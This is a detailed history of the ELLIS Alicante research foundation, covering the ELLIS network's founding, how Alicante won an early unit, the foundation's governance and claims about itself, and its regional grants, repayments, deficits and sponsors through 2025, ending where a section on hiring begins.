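# The founding and history of the ELLIS Alicante foundation

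## What ELLIS is and how it chose its first units

ELLIS Alicante is a private nonprofit research foundation in Alicante, on Spain's Mediterranean coast. It studies the relationship between people and artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientist Nuria Oliver co-founded it in May 2020 and directs it. Its name comes from the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. ELLIS lets research groups in many cities use its name. It calls these groups units, and Alicante was among the first 17 it chose.

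### Why researchers founded ELLIS

The idea for ELLIS goes back to an open letter of 24 April 2018, which ELLIS (2018) keeps on its website with some later additions. Almost 200 researchers wrote it, according to Nature's *Europe’s AI researchers launch professional body over fears of falling behind* (2018). They complained that Europe was not keeping up. Many of the best laboratories and places to do a doctorate were in North America, they wrote, and both North America and China were investing much more than Europe. Basic research was also moving into companies, which paid better than universities and still gave scientists considerable freedom, and most of the leading companies were under American or Chinese control. US companies were constantly trying to recruit virtually all of the top people at Europe's few remaining strong centres.

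The signatories wanted an intergovernmental organisation modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), with sites in several countries. Each site could grow to the size of a major institute of the Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research. That meant around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million within ten years. They thought existing funding structures were too slow and wanted to start in 2018.

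That year they managed to start a professional association. ELLIS (2018) announced it on 6 December in Montreal at NeurIPS, the leading international conference on machine learning. (A slide by ELLIS (2021) dates the founding to 4 December, but the network's press releases give the 6th.) Others shared the founders' worry about losing scientists. Research Professional News' *AI society launched amid competition concerns* (2018) discussed the launch alongside a separate report on an academic brain drain.

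The supporters on launch day included Audi, Bosch and Siemens, as well as Amazon, Facebook and Google. Recruiting by companies like the last three had alarmed the letter's signatories, who had nevertheless conceded that American laboratories in Europe make their surroundings more attractive to students and train people who later found companies. Oliver, then director of research in data science at Vodafone, also gave a statement of support, in which she stressed the importance of attracting and keeping talent.

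### Research programmes, doctorates and units

An intergovernmental laboratory needs governments to agree, so ELLIS went ahead with what scientists could organise themselves. A position paper from May 2020 described the result as a strategy with three pillars (ELLIS, 2020).

One consists of research programmes, each connecting selected scientists, called fellows, who work on the same subject in different countries. ELLIS began with eleven programmes and more than 100 researchers, on subjects from robot learning to climate science. The model was a Canadian programme that pays its fellows CAN$30,000 a year to use as they like and brings them together at two workshops. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, reviewed the proposals for ELLIS. Oliver became one of three directors of the programme on human-centric machine learning, which studies problems such as discrimination by algorithms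 and the manipulation of people's decisions. The Alicante unit later took up the same field.

The doctoral programme adds to the universities' own programmes. Students apply once, through a central portal, and their main supervisor's university awards the degree. A second supervisor comes from elsewhere in the network, and the student spends at least six months abroad or in an industrial laboratory. For the first central round, in 2020, ELLIS reported 1,339 applicants, 50 nominations by supervisors and 75 doctoral students and postdocs.

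Units are the local part of the network. The researchers behind ELLIS had set out the plan for them in April 2019, after a meeting in Stuttgart with the head of the state government. ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) described two sizes of site. A unit would sit inside an existing institution and have at least €1.5 million a year. An ELLIS Institute would also need money for a building, and its annual budget would rise to €30 million. The institutes were the laboratories from the 2018 letter under a new name, and the units could open in the meantime.

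ELLIS still defines units and institutes in much this way. Units bring together scientists at existing institutions, and institutes are newly created centres. Alicante fits neither definition neatly, since it has the status of a unit but its backers created it from nothing. ELLIS allowed for this in the position paper, which described units as either located at leading institutions or "created from scratch".

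### The call and its conditions

ELLIS opened the competition on 7 September 2019. ELLIS (2019) invited proposals for units only, with a deadline of 1 November, and announced further deadlines for March and July 2020. Applicants had ten pages to describe their research plans, proposed faculty and expected number of doctoral students. They also had to cover diversity, infrastructure, links with other sites, and plans for start-ups and public outreach.

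The call required at least €500,000 a year for faculty salaries. ELLIS also expected another budget of at least €1 million a year, which could include money from industry and funding agencies. Together these make the €1.5 million that ELLIS quoted in its later announcements. The funders and the host institution had to sign a written agreement for at least five years, so the minimum commitment was €7.5 million.

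This was harder for some applicants than for others. ELLIS let hosts count existing structures and funding, so a university that employed several machine learning professors was probably paying the salary part already, while a new centre had to find all of the money. ELLIS did not give the chosen units a grant, and it expected each one to spend €300,000 of its yearly budget on the network: visitors, joint events, coordinators or students in the doctoral programme.

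Units owed the network other things too:

- A committee of ELLIS scientists from other locations had to approve every faculty member, both those in the proposal and anyone who joined later.
- Units had to host researchers from elsewhere in the network.
- They had to share ELLIS's branding and coordinate press releases with its central press office.
- The head of each unit would join a group of experts advising national and European policymakers.

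ELLIS also wanted units to free their scientists from heavy teaching loads and from administrative obstacles to working with industry. It set no numerical requirement for this. Under the call, the sites committee and the ELLIS board would judge whether a proposal met the network's aims well enough.

An international committee of ELLIS fellows reviewed the proposals. ELLIS (2019) said that, to avoid conflicts of interest, only scientists from outside an applicant's country reviewed its proposal. That was a sensible precaution against national favouritism, but the circle of people involved was still small. In May 2020, three of the four members of ELLIS's temporary board (Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Max Welling) were directors of units on the first list. The fourth, Barbara Caputo, headed a unit in Turin by that September. None of this shows favouritism, and the founders of a scientific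 society are often the obvious people to run its sites. Still, the reviewers were judging colleagues with whom they were building ELLIS, so the selection carries less weight than an outside review would.

### The first 17 units, and the next 13

ELLIS announced its first units on 10 December 2019, at NeurIPS in Vancouver. It had received 28 proposals from 13 countries and selected 17, in ten European countries and Israel. The selected sites were Alicante, Amsterdam, Copenhagen, Darmstadt, Delft, Freiburg, Helsinki, Lausanne, Leuven, Linz, Oxford, Prague, Saarbrücken, Tel Aviv, Tübingen, Vienna and Zürich. Alicante is listed in that day's press release, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems ELLIS establishes 17 ELLIS* (2019), and in University of Oxford's notice about its own unit, *New Oxford unit created as part of ELLIS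 effort*.

This was strong company for a city without an established machine learning centre. In an interview with AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación, *Entrevista> Nuria Oliver / Directora de la Fundación Ellis Alicante*, Oliver compared it to getting into the Champions League. The comparison fits the other members better than it fits the odds of getting in, since ELLIS accepted about 60% of the proposals in the first round. It kept others under review, including those from Cambridge and the Italian Institute of Technology, which it accepted within months.

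ELLIS said the 17 units had secured more than €200 million in funding for five years. This was the units' own money, and some of it must have been money their hosts would have spent on research anyway. The average was about €2.4 million a year per unit, well above the minimum of €1.5 million. Linz expected about €25 million over the five years, while the Valencian regional government promised Alicante exactly the minimum.

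By May 2020 ELLIS had accepted eleven more units, and two more followed over the summer. It inaugurated all 30 in an online ceremony on 15 September 2020. Cyber Valley's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe* (2020) reports that the units were in 14 European countries and that the total commitment was about €300 million over five years, a fifth of it for network activities. The 14 countries include Israel, which had two units. Alicante was again on the list, now under the new foundation's name.

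The network has kept growing. ELLIS counted 42 units in 17 countries in its annual report for 2025. In May 2026 it welcomed seven "new" units, but two were the existing Prague and Copenhagen units, enlarged to cover all of Czechia and Denmark. In the autumn it added the Côte d'Azur, Hamburg, Innsbruck, Ireland and Norway units. The latest count, from mid-November 2026, is 49 units, one associate unit (a promising group that still lacks a full unit's resources) and two institutes, in 21 countries. The ten units that were actually new would have brought the total to 52, so a few units have presumably merged or left.

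Units can leave the network, since they have to reapply for membership after five years. ELLIS (2026) announced in April 2026 that it had extended the membership of 25 units after reviewing their achievements and plans, scientific strength, part in the doctoral programme, gender diversity, service to the network and joint work with other units. A month later, ELLIS still described Oliver as director of ELLIS Alicante and a member of the committee responsible for units, so Alicante evidently remained in the network.

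### The claim to be the only unit in Spain

ELLIS Alicante (2020) described itself on 25 May 2020, the day it was created, as the only ELLIS centre in Spain and the first in Southern Europe, which it defined as Portugal, France, Spain and Italy. The claim about Spain was correct, as Alicante was the only Spanish unit among the 28 that ELLIS had accepted by that month and among the 30 units in September.

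The claim about Southern Europe is true only in the sense that ELLIS chose Alicante first. None of the 17 units chosen in December 2019 was in Portugal, France or Italy, so Alicante was the first chosen in those countries or Spain. But by the time the foundation made the claim, ELLIS had also accepted Genoa, Lisbon and Paris, and all three officially opened on the same day as Alicante. Anyone who took "first" to mean "only" would have been misled. The foundation counts France as part of Southern Europe, but excluding it doesn't change the result, and Greece had no unit on either list.

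Alicante was the only Spanish unit for a little over two years after the foundation's creation, until ELLIS admitted Madrid, a partnership of the region's six public universities, as its 35th unit. *ELLIS se expande aún más* (2022), a press release from Universidad de Alcalá, one of the six, dates this to 29 June 2022. Four units in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had joined before Madrid, according to Cyber Valley's *ELLIS continues to grow*. Barcelona joined after Madrid, with 21 researchers and the backing of the Catalan government, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Barcelona hosts one of the new ELLIS units* (2023), dated 17 March 2023.

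The foundation's press releases did not consistently reflect this. On 10 May, in *Lanzamiento de NAIXUS, la Red Global de Centros de Excelencia* (ELLIS Alicante, 2022), the foundation called itself the only Spanish unit ("la única unidad española"), which was true for another seven weeks. By November, ELLIS Alicante (2022) had changed this to the *first* Spanish unit ("la primera"), and ELLIS Alicante (2023) used the same wording in February 2023. But on 19 June 2023, in a release about a joint research unit with the University of Alicante, ELLIS Alicante (2023) went back to "la única". By then Spain had three units, and the statement had been false for almost a year.

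The mistake was probably careless. The June 2023 paragraph repeats the phrases of May 2022 almost word for word, including the "scientific startup" spirit and the claim to be the only unit devoted to its subject, so somebody probably pasted in an old description. Oliver, the foundation's director, certainly knew about Barcelona, because as vice president of ELLIS she had publicly welcomed it and three other new units in ELLIS's announcement. The mistake did not become the standard wording. In a February 2026 release, ELLIS Alicante (2026) again described itself as the first Spanish unit, which is correct. It also called itself the only unit created from scratch. ELLIS's *Alicante*, the unit's profile on the network's website, likewise describes it as the only one that began as a new nonprofit research foundation.

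## Why Alicante was chosen and how the foundation was set up

Most ELLIS units began inside a university or institute that already employed their scientists. The people behind the Alicante bid had no such institution, but they had Nuria Oliver and a regional government willing to provide funding.

### Oliver and the bid of 2019

Oliver comes from Alicante and went to a public secondary school there, according to Universidad Miguel Hernández's *Laudatio Honoris Causa Nuria Oliver* (2018), the speech for her honorary doctorate. She studied telecommunications engineering in Madrid and earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fundación Banco Sabadell's *Currículum Nuria Oliver* (2025) lists her later jobs, including researcher at Microsoft, scientific director at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica and director of data science research at Vodafone. She had spent much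 of her career in the kind of company laboratory that ELLIS hoped to compete with and was one of the network's founders, so she was well placed to know what ELLIS wanted when it opened its first call for units in September 2019.

The money was harder to secure. Applicants had just under eight weeks to find the €1.5 million a year that ELLIS required. Oliver told AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación that the Valencian government had already been working on an AI strategy for some time, and that it offered the minimum funding for a proposal because ELLIS's plans fitted the strategy well. In Nayar Systems' *Interview with Nuria Oliver* (2022), she again said that this commitment had made the bid possible. The timing makes her account plausible, since a government about to publish plans for AI can promise money faster than one with no such plans.

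Her account leaves open who approached whom. Ximo Puig, then president of the region, described the foundation mainly as policy. When he and Oliver presented it in May 2020, he called it the "response" to a "relevant" challenge in AI, according to a headline that ELLIS Alicante collected with its announcement. The government wanted its money to be a "driving force" for cooperation between the public and private sectors. Oliver spoke that day about the passion and generosity of the people who had helped, and about the opportunities that Spain loses when public bodies, companies and civil society don't talk to each other. Her emphasis on the coalition is compatible with Puig's account, and she gave the government full credit for funding the bid.

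The reviewers' reasons are less certain. In a draft funding agreement from 2021, the Valencian government and the foundation attributed ELLIS's choice to the government's support as host of the unit and to Oliver's technical backing. Both parties had an interest in this explanation because it gave each of them credit. It does fit the circumstances, though. Alicante had no established centre, so the reviewers had to judge a plan, a promise of money and the scientist who would lead the work.

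### Why Alicante and not a bigger city

ELLIS chose between proposals, so a city could get a unit only if somebody there submitted one with the required funding. Madrid and Barcelona have far more researchers than Alicante, but it is unclear whether anyone in either city applied in 2019. Both cities got units later, so Alicante's early success probably had more to do with being ready in time than with having stronger research.

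The choice of Alicante over Valencia is harder to explain. Valencia is the region's capital and largest city, and the Valencian government could presumably have supported a bid from there. When AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación asked Oliver why Alicante had a unit, she cited the regional strategy and funding, which explain why the region had one but not why it was in Alicante.

Two local facts probably explain the choice of Alicante. Oliver, who has an international reputation, is from the city, and the government was promoting a technology business district there, the Distrito Digital. O'Reilly (2019) reported in Euro Weekly News that, at a Christmas toast with the city's journalists nine days after ELLIS announced its first units, Puig promised an agreement with Aalto University in Finland. He expected the agreement to bring companies connected with the European Space Agency to the district.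 An AI laboratory was an obvious addition to such a plan, although this is an inference from the timing and from where the foundation later moved.

### The Valencian AI strategy

The strategy that Oliver mentioned dates from 16 December 2019, about six weeks after the deadline for bids and six days after ELLIS announced the winners, so the government could already treat the Alicante unit as secured.

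ELLIS Alicante summarised the strategy in a sponsorship brochure, *La elite investigadora en Alicante*. The strategy aimed to improve people's quality of life and grow the regional economy by investing in AI research and in the use of AI by Valencian businesses. The brochure also quotes the strategy's forecast that widespread adoption of AI could double Spain's rate of economic growth and create a million jobs. That forecast is for the whole Spanish economy and can't be used to estimate what one laboratory could do for Alicante.

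According to the Generalitat Valenciana's draft funding agreement for 2024 (*Proyecto de convenio*), the strategy provided for a research centre within the ELLIS network that would link AI research with start-ups, share its results and work with Europe's best researchers. A separate regional plan for digital transformation included the unit as a way to attract AI talent from abroad.

Puig, Oliver and the regional minister for innovation, Carolina Pascual, took part in a presentation of the strategy in Castellón on 4 February 2020. ABC's *Alcón destaca el potencial de la UJI para convertirse en "hub tecnológico"* (2020) described Oliver as director of the ELLIS centre in Alicante, almost four months before the centre legally existed.

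### The deed, the founders and the endowment

The founders signed the deed creating the foundation on 25 May 2020, and Puig and Oliver presented it by videoconference the same day. The Valencian register of foundations entered the foundation in June as number 236A. A Spanish foundation becomes a legal person only when it enters the register, which is probably why ELLIS's *Discover the Sites* (2025) dates the foundation's creation to June. The board of trustees (the *patronato*) needed a president who could sign for it, and on 27 October 2020 the regional justice department registered Christof Beaupoil's appointment to the post. He was still president when he wrote the opening letter of ELLIS Alicante's annual report for 2025.

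The founding announcement mentions 40 founders who each gave €1,000, for a total of €40,000. ELLIS Alicante's *Balance de PYMESFL a 31 de diciembre de 2025 y 2024* lists a founding endowment of €42,000. The extra €2,000 was already included by the end of 2021, for which the foundation's *Cuentas anuales 2022* gives the same figure.

Sources also differ on the number of donors. ELLIS Alicante's *Governance* describes them as 40 members of Spanish civil society, whereas Oliver told Nayar Systems in November 2022 that there were 35 individuals and one legal entity. If the 35 individuals gave €1,000 each and the legal entity gave €7,000, the total would be exactly €42,000, but this is a guess, and it would mean the announcement was wrong about both the number of donors and the equal shares. Alternatively, two more people may have given €1,000 each after the announcement, in which case Oliver's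 later count was wrong.

The discrepancy matters little financially, since €42,000 equals about ten days of the €1.5 million a year that the government had promised. But the donations made the foundation a private initiative with dozens of supporters, when it could have been a government laboratory.

ELLIS Alicante's page about its main funder, *Generalitat Valenciana*, calls the government its "founding partner" and refers to the government's "creation" of ELLIS Alicante. Legally, the donors created the foundation, but they would have had no ELLIS unit to create without the government's commitment the previous autumn, so the page fairly describes who made the project possible.

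### A private foundation with public money

ELLIS Alicante is a private foundation outside the regional public sector. It comes under the Valencian law on foundations, which covers those that work mainly in the region (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 1999). The law requires the foundation to spend at least 70% of its net income on its purposes, within the year it receives the money or the following four years.

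The Valencian government holds the honorary presidency, presumably a ceremonial role. Unpaid trustees govern the foundation, and one of them is Bernhard Schölkopf, the president of ELLIS. The foundation says it chooses trustees for their expertise and experience, and that none of them are founders or represent funders. The board can appoint a director to run the foundation, and Oliver holds that post. Two other bodies have no power to govern. A board of outside scientists comments on the research, usually once a year, and the prominent people on a "trustees committee" act as ambassadors and help raise money.

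The foundation was once less strict about keeping funders off its board. Its sponsorship brochure, from when ELLIS had 34 units, offered a seat to companies in the top "platinum" category. If any sponsor accepted, its representative has since left. The offer suggests that the foundation was willing to trade its independence from funders when it was short of private money.

Oliver also served as the regional presidency's commissioner for AI and data science in the fight against COVID-19 from March 2020 to April 2022. Castellón Información (2021) gave her title as commissioner for the Valencian AI strategy. For almost two years, a co-founder of the foundation therefore held an official post under the president whose government was its main funder. This made the private foundation less separate from the government in practice than it was formally, though there is no evidence that she misused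 the position, and the region understandably wanted her help during the pandemic.

The foundation has obligations to both the government and ELLIS. The 2024 agreement restricts the government's grant to running costs, scientific meetings and research in the foundation's three areas: models of human behaviour, interactive systems, and the ethics and social impact of AI. It covers only expenses strictly necessary for that work. The foundation's first accounts, *Memoria PYME ESFL del Ejercicio Anual*, summarise its statutes, which provide for recruiting and evaluating researchers jointly with the ELLIS association in Germany. The statutes also allow the foundation to carry out economic activities that serve the association's purposes as well as its own.

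These obligations mostly fit together, because both the network and the regional government want good researchers to come to Alicante. The government also wants local benefits, so the statutes commit the foundation to economic and social impact in its home territory. It might therefore be disappointed if a scientist published excellent work and then moved abroad, even if the network was satisfied.

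### Starting without a university

Oliver's main argument for a new foundation was flexibility. She told AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación that in Spain a nonprofit foundation is the most flexible way to offer internationally competitive working conditions. The conditions she described to Nayar Systems included competitive salaries, little bureaucracy, financial stability for longer projects, intellectual freedom and no teaching.

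The founders wrote some of this into article 5 of the statutes, which requires the foundation to offer researchers globally competitive salaries and to let them work with companies, hold positions in them and start their own. These terms responded directly to the complaint in the 2018 open letter about losing scientists to companies. The foundation has no students of its own to teach, so it can easily spare researchers heavy teaching loads, as ELLIS wanted.

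However, the legal form permits high salaries without providing the money for them, and a new foundation has no professors already on a university's payroll and no parent institution to cover a bad year. By the end of 2022, losses had more than used up the endowment, leaving the foundation with negative equity of about €12,000. In that year's accounts, its management justified treating it as a going concern partly by the financial support it expected from the Valencian government. A university department with the same small deficit would hardly have had to show that it could survive.

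The foundation also can't award degrees, a serious limitation for a member of a network built partly around doctoral training, so its students enrol elsewhere. In 2022 Oliver said that four doctoral students were studying at the University of Alicante and would not otherwise have come to the city. Two of the foundation's researchers, Aditya Gulati and Adrián Arnaiz-Rodríguez, completed doctoral theses at that university in 2025.

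The foundation and the university signed an agreement on 13 July 2022 to promote AI research together. AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación's *La Universidad de Alicante y la Fundación ELLIS se alían para impulsar* (2022) reports that Oliver signed it with the university's rector, Amparo Navarro, who hoped it would help make both the city and the university leaders in AI. Oliver described the agreement as a way to strengthen existing ties. The foundation had also written a letter supporting the university's planned degree in AI engineering. The foundation still relied on the university for some things, since its students could get their doctorates there, but it avoided the university's employment rules and teaching duties.

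### Is it the only unit created from scratch?

The foundation has made this claim in several forms. The sponsorship brochure called it the only unit "created from scratch". Oliver told AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación in 2022 that it was the only unit in the network with its own legal personality. Its current website describes it as "uniquely established as an independent non-profit research foundation".

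Oliver's version is the easiest to test. Alicante differs from the usual arrangement because the unit and the foundation are the same organisation. A unit at a university is legally part of the university, and a partnership such as Madrid's belongs to several. ELLIS's profile of the unit adds little support, because it shares phrases with the foundation's brochure and Alicante probably supplied the text. In its 2025 article, ELLIS called Alicante the only unit "created from scratch and dedicated to this topic", which could just mean that no other unit is both.

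The claim is probably true of units, but it would be false for the network as a whole, since the two ELLIS institutes are also new centres. A single new unit with its own foundation would make it false, possibly without anyone in Alicante noticing, as happened with the claim about Spain.

The phrase "from scratch" is also only partly accurate. The founders created a legal entity and had to build a research team, but they started with a government's promise of funding, the ELLIS name and space on a university campus.

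### The two addresses

The foundation's registered address is still the University of Alicante's campus in San Vicente del Raspeig, a town next to Alicante, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Transparency Portal*. Its offices and tax address are at Muelle de Poniente 5, in the Distrito Digital buildings at the port of Alicante.

De Miguel (2022) writes in *ELLIS Alicante publishes its Annual Report 2021* that the pandemic delayed the start of the foundation's operations until October 2021, when it opened its first laboratory in the university's science park. Oliver still described the science park as its base in the summer of 2022. The foundation later moved to the port but kept the campus as its registered address. This may be because a Spanish foundation's statutes have to include its registered address, so changing it involves more paperwork than renting an office.

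## How the foundation has been funded

When Puig and Oliver presented the foundation in May 2020, the Valencian government had committed €1.5 million a year, which would have come to €7.5 million over the five years that ELLIS required. Regional grants for 2021 to 2025 total about €1.6 million, including some money that the government still owed in May 2026. The government offered €1.5 million a year at first, but the foundation used only a small part of it, and the government later offered less.

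### From €1.5 million to €380,000

The first regional grant was small, listed by ELLIS Alicante as €120,000 for 2020. It helped pay for setting up the foundation, its website and its research on data science against COVID-19. The government later demanded almost half of it back. According to ELLIS Alicante's *Balance de PYMESFL comparativo a 31 de diciembre de 2023 y 2022*, the foundation repaid €58,643 plus interest in June 2022, appealed unsuccessfully to the regional innovation ministry, and then took the case to the region's high court. The court had not ruled when the foundation drew up its 2023 accounts. The foundation had apparently not recovered the money by the end of 2025, since its later accounts show no income of that size.

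The first large grant was for 2021. The draft agreement set a maximum of €1.5 million, and the two sides signed for that amount on 1 September. The foundation then gave up half the grant. In May 2023 it returned another €517,283 that it had not spent, and in September it repaid €136,750 that the government had reclaimed after reviewing its expenses. The foundation kept about €96,000, or 6% of the original award.

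The foundation kept more of the grant for 2022, but it again gave up €750,000, left €392,077 of the rest unspent and had to repay €4,563.

| Grant for | Date of award | Awarded | Kept or still due |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 4 December 2020 | €120,000 | €61,357 |
| 2021 | 1 September 2021 | €1,500,000 | €95,967 |
| 2022 | 21 November 2022 | €1,500,000 | €353,360 |
| 2023 | 9 December 2023 | €1,500,000 | €366,896 |
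| 2024 | 4 December 2024 | €500,000 | €400,000 |
| 2025 | 19 November 2025 | €380,000 | €379,920 |

The last column is the award minus everything the foundation gave up, did not use or had to repay, calculated from its accounts.

ELLIS Alicante gives the award for 2023 as €1.5 million in the notes on its grants but as €460,000 in a list of agreements. The larger figure is probably right, because the foundation also recorded €1.5 million as owed to it, then removed the €1.13 million for which it had no expenses. Either way, it claimed only €366,896.

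Between 2021 and 2024, the award fell by two thirds, while the amount the foundation could use roughly quadrupled.

### How a named grant works

The Valencian government supports the foundation through a named grant (*subvención nominativa*). The regional budget names the foundation as the recipient, so it doesn't have to compete for the money. But it needs a new grant every year, and the amount in the budget is only a maximum. The foundation has to document its spending, and the government pays for the expenses it accepts. The government can reclaim any overpayment with interest. The foundation pays its auditor €7,500 a year to check its accounts and its documentation of public grants.

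According to ELLIS Alicante, the ministry awarded the foundation's 2025 grant on 19 November, with six weeks of the year left. The grant came from two budget lines, €370,000 from one and €10,000 from the other. The government had paid none of it by the end of December. On 15 May 2026 the foundation received €152,000, or 40%, through a payment service in which a bank pays bills on a customer's behalf. By then it had waited more than 16 months for any money towards its January 2025 salaries and rent.

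The foundation used almost all of this grant and expected to return only €80. It says the grant fell €40,000 short of what it had hoped for, and that this limited some of its planned activities. Its plan for the year had included €410,000 in public grants, which is €30,000 more than the award. The €40,000 roughly matches the difference between the plan and the €370,330 that the foundation booked as regional income that year.

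Late payment can also force the foundation to borrow. At the end of 2024, ELLIS Alicante had €10,244 in cash and had drawn €169,602 from a bank credit line, according to its *Cuentas Anuales de PYMES-ESFL del ejercicio 2024*. The government owed it €400,000 at the time and paid in February 2025.

The foundation received no new cash from its €366,896 grant for 2023. It still owed the government €406,308 from the 2022 grant, including interest, so in 2024 the government deducted the 2023 grant from that debt.

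### Why the foundation received so much less

One possible explanation is slow hiring, which fits 2021 and 2022 best. The foundation opened its first laboratory in October 2021 and spent only €65,001 on staff that year, so it could not realistically have used €1.5 million. In 2022 it planned to spend €995,255 on staff but spent €382,433. Lack of cash was probably not the main obstacle then, since it had started the year with €645,835 in the bank, much of it unspent grant money that it later returned.

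The accounts don't explain why hiring fell so far behind, but the grant may have contributed. The foundation signed the 2022 agreement only on 21 November, and a cautious employer would hesitate to offer multi-year contracts based on a one-year grant it hadn't yet signed. Competition for AI researchers may also have mattered, but that is a guess.

ELLIS Alicante budgeted €1.68 million for spending and investment in 2023 but spent €676,102, including the repayment of old grants. It blamed the underspending on the late agreement, signed on 9 December, and said that uncertainty about its cash had prevented some planned activities. The explanation is believable, because the foundation had returned more than €660,000 to the government between May and September. Still, the plan was very ambitious for an organisation that had spent about a third of its budget the year before.

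The rules of the grant made all of this worse, because each year the foundation had to return whatever it had not spent of the €1.5 million. It could not hire slowly in the first year and use the unspent money to catch up later, as a university department with a five-year budget might.

Budget choices matter more from 2024, when the award dropped to €500,000. The foundation had planned on €850,000 in public grants. ELLIS Alicante says the smaller amount and late signing and payment limited its work. No source gives the government's reasons, but it may have been responding to the foundation's record, since offering €1.5 million to an organisation that has never used more than €370,000 ties up money the region could spend elsewhere.

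In 2024 the foundation still left €100,000 unused, though it used the whole €400,000 for running costs. The unused money was in a separate budget line, apparently for investments, and the foundation bought only €3,682 worth of equipment that year. By 2025 it was using practically everything it received, so its spending was limited mainly by the size of the award and no longer by its ability to use the money.

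The awards fell after the regional government changed in 2023 and Puig, who had championed the foundation, left office. The new government may have been less interested in the project than he was, but the foundation doesn't mention the change of government as a cause in its accounts. The new government also signed the €1.5 million agreement for 2023 before reducing the next award, and the yearly gap between promise and payment was widest for 2021 and 2022, when Puig's government had agreed the full €1.5 million.

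ELLIS had set €1.5 million a year as the minimum for a unit. Alicante remained in the network even though its spending peaked at about half that amount, so ELLIS either counted resources that don't appear in the foundation's accounts or did not enforce the minimum strictly.

### Three deficits and a recovery

The foundation ended 2020 with a surplus of €40,123. It then lost money for three years:

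| Year | Spending | Result | Net equity at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | €343,528 | −€27,176 | €54,947 |
| 2022 | €565,556 | −€60,002 | −€11,915 |
| 2023 | €672,029 | −€88,031 | −€95,563 |
| 2024 | €761,216 | €60,448 | −€34,006 |
| 2025 | €738,276 | €56,313 | €35,776 |

Net equity is what the foundation would have left after paying all its debts. It was lowest at the end of 2023. It was still negative a year later but had begun to recover.

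Repayments to the government account for most of the losses. The spending for 2022 includes the €58,643 from the disputed COVID-19 grant, without which the foundation would almost have broken even. In 2023 it had to cover €141,312 in reclaimed grants, plus interest. Without the repayments it would have had a surplus of about €53,000. The foundation had spent the money it had to return in earlier years, expecting the government to cover the expenses, so it had to pay for them itself.

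The repayments also make the foundation's growth look smoother than it was. Excluding them, it spent about €507,000 in 2022, €531,000 in 2023 and €761,000 in 2024. Staff costs rose by about €145,000 in 2024 and rent by almost €99,000.

The foundation's rent rose from €15,925 in 2023 to €117,460 in 2025, nearly a third of its regional grant, because of its new offices at the port. It has a deposit of €15,680 with the Distrito Digital. If the district is also the landlord, some of the regional government's grant goes back into a project that the same government promotes. The offices may well be worth the rent, but it is a large fixed cost for an organisation whose main grant arrives late and changes every year.

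Two surpluses then made up for most of the earlier losses, which Valencian law required the foundation to cover before using the money for anything else. The final figure of €35,776 overstates the recovery because it includes €18,137 in grants for equipment. Without those, the foundation had €17,639, less than half of what its founders had given it. Even so, ELLIS Alicante ended 2025 with €136,259 in cash and almost no bank debt, a clear improvement on the year before.

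### A more varied income

The regional government is still the foundation's largest funder, but its share of income fell from about 74% in 2021 to 47% in 2025. The share fell even though the government's contribution didn't shrink, because income from other sources grew about fivefold, from €82,000 to €424,000.

In 2025 ELLIS Alicante booked €747,653 in grants and donations:

| Source | Amount | Share |
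|---|---:|---:|
| Valencian government | €370,330 | 49.5% |
| Intel | €141,471 | 18.9% |
| Banco Sabadell Foundation | €103,628 | 13.9% |
| ELIAS, an EU research project | €103,018 | 13.8% |
| Private donations | €29,206 | 3.9% |

The foundation also had €25,000 in sponsorship, the same amount as its agreement that year with the industrial gas company Nippon Gases. Its other supporters have included the BBVA Foundation, the foundation of the ferry company Baleària, and CaixaBank, whose annual agreements are worth €5,000 each.

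Unlike the regional grant, EU projects provide an agreed sum for several years. The foundation's share of ELIAS, which the University of Trento coordinates, is €329,000 for 2023 to 2027. By the end of 2025 it had booked about €293,000 of this, leaving about €36,000 for the last two years. ELLIOT, a larger project coordinated by the Greek research centre CERTH, will replace this income, bringing the foundation €596,250 between 2025 and 2029, or about €149,000 a year.

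At the end of 2025 the foundation held or was waiting for €814,847 in unspent grants, up from €395,250 a year earlier. The 2025 total is more than it spends in a year. Each grant has its own purpose, so the foundation can't treat the money as a general reserve, but it can plan further ahead than it could in 2023.

### Company money and research on AI ethics

Much of the newer money comes from companies or their foundations, which is awkward for a centre that studies the ethics and social effects of AI. Intel makes processors that AI systems run on, and banks can use AI to make decisions about their customers. Banco Sabadell itself also has a cooperation agreement on AI with ELLIS Alicante, separate from the €80,000 a year that the bank's charitable foundation gives for doctoral grants.

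Nothing in the accounts suggests that a sponsor has altered or suppressed a result. The more likely risk is that researchers choose subjects that sponsors like, or hesitate to criticise a company whose money pays a colleague's salary. Intel's contribution in 2025 was two and a half times the foundation's surplus, so losing it would have hurt the foundation financially.

The foundation calls each of its agreements with Intel an "Unrestricted Open IP Research Gift", and this name is its main stated safeguard. It suggests that Intel attaches no conditions to the money and doesn't get exclusive rights to the results. However, ELLIS Alicante lists one gift for Oliver's research on responsible systems combining humans and AI, and another for improving the fairness, safety and truthfulness of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Both subjects suit the foundation, and the second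 could easily produce findings that AI companies dislike. But Intel still influences the research agenda by choosing which proposals to fund.

The foundation also says that its trustees don't represent funders, and it publishes how much its main funders contribute. Publishing this is particularly useful because it lets outsiders compare a study with the list of sponsors. Even with both practices, researchers could still avoid a subject for fear of losing money.

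Public funding has a similar weakness. A centre that relied on the regional government for three quarters of its income would have had good reason to be careful about criticising that government's use of AI. Company and EU money has reduced that dependence. No single funder now provides more than half of the foundation's income, so it is probably freer than it was in 2021.

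## Who was hired and how the foundation grew

For more than a year after the founders signed the deed, the foundation had research money but no employees. It then hired a team that has never had more than eleven people at the end of a year.

### The launch in October 2021

ELLIS Alicante's brochure *Inteligencia Artificial Responsable y para el Bien Social* gives October 2021 as the foundation's launch date. De Miguel, the foundation's head of operations, says it also hired its first researchers, managers and support staff that month.

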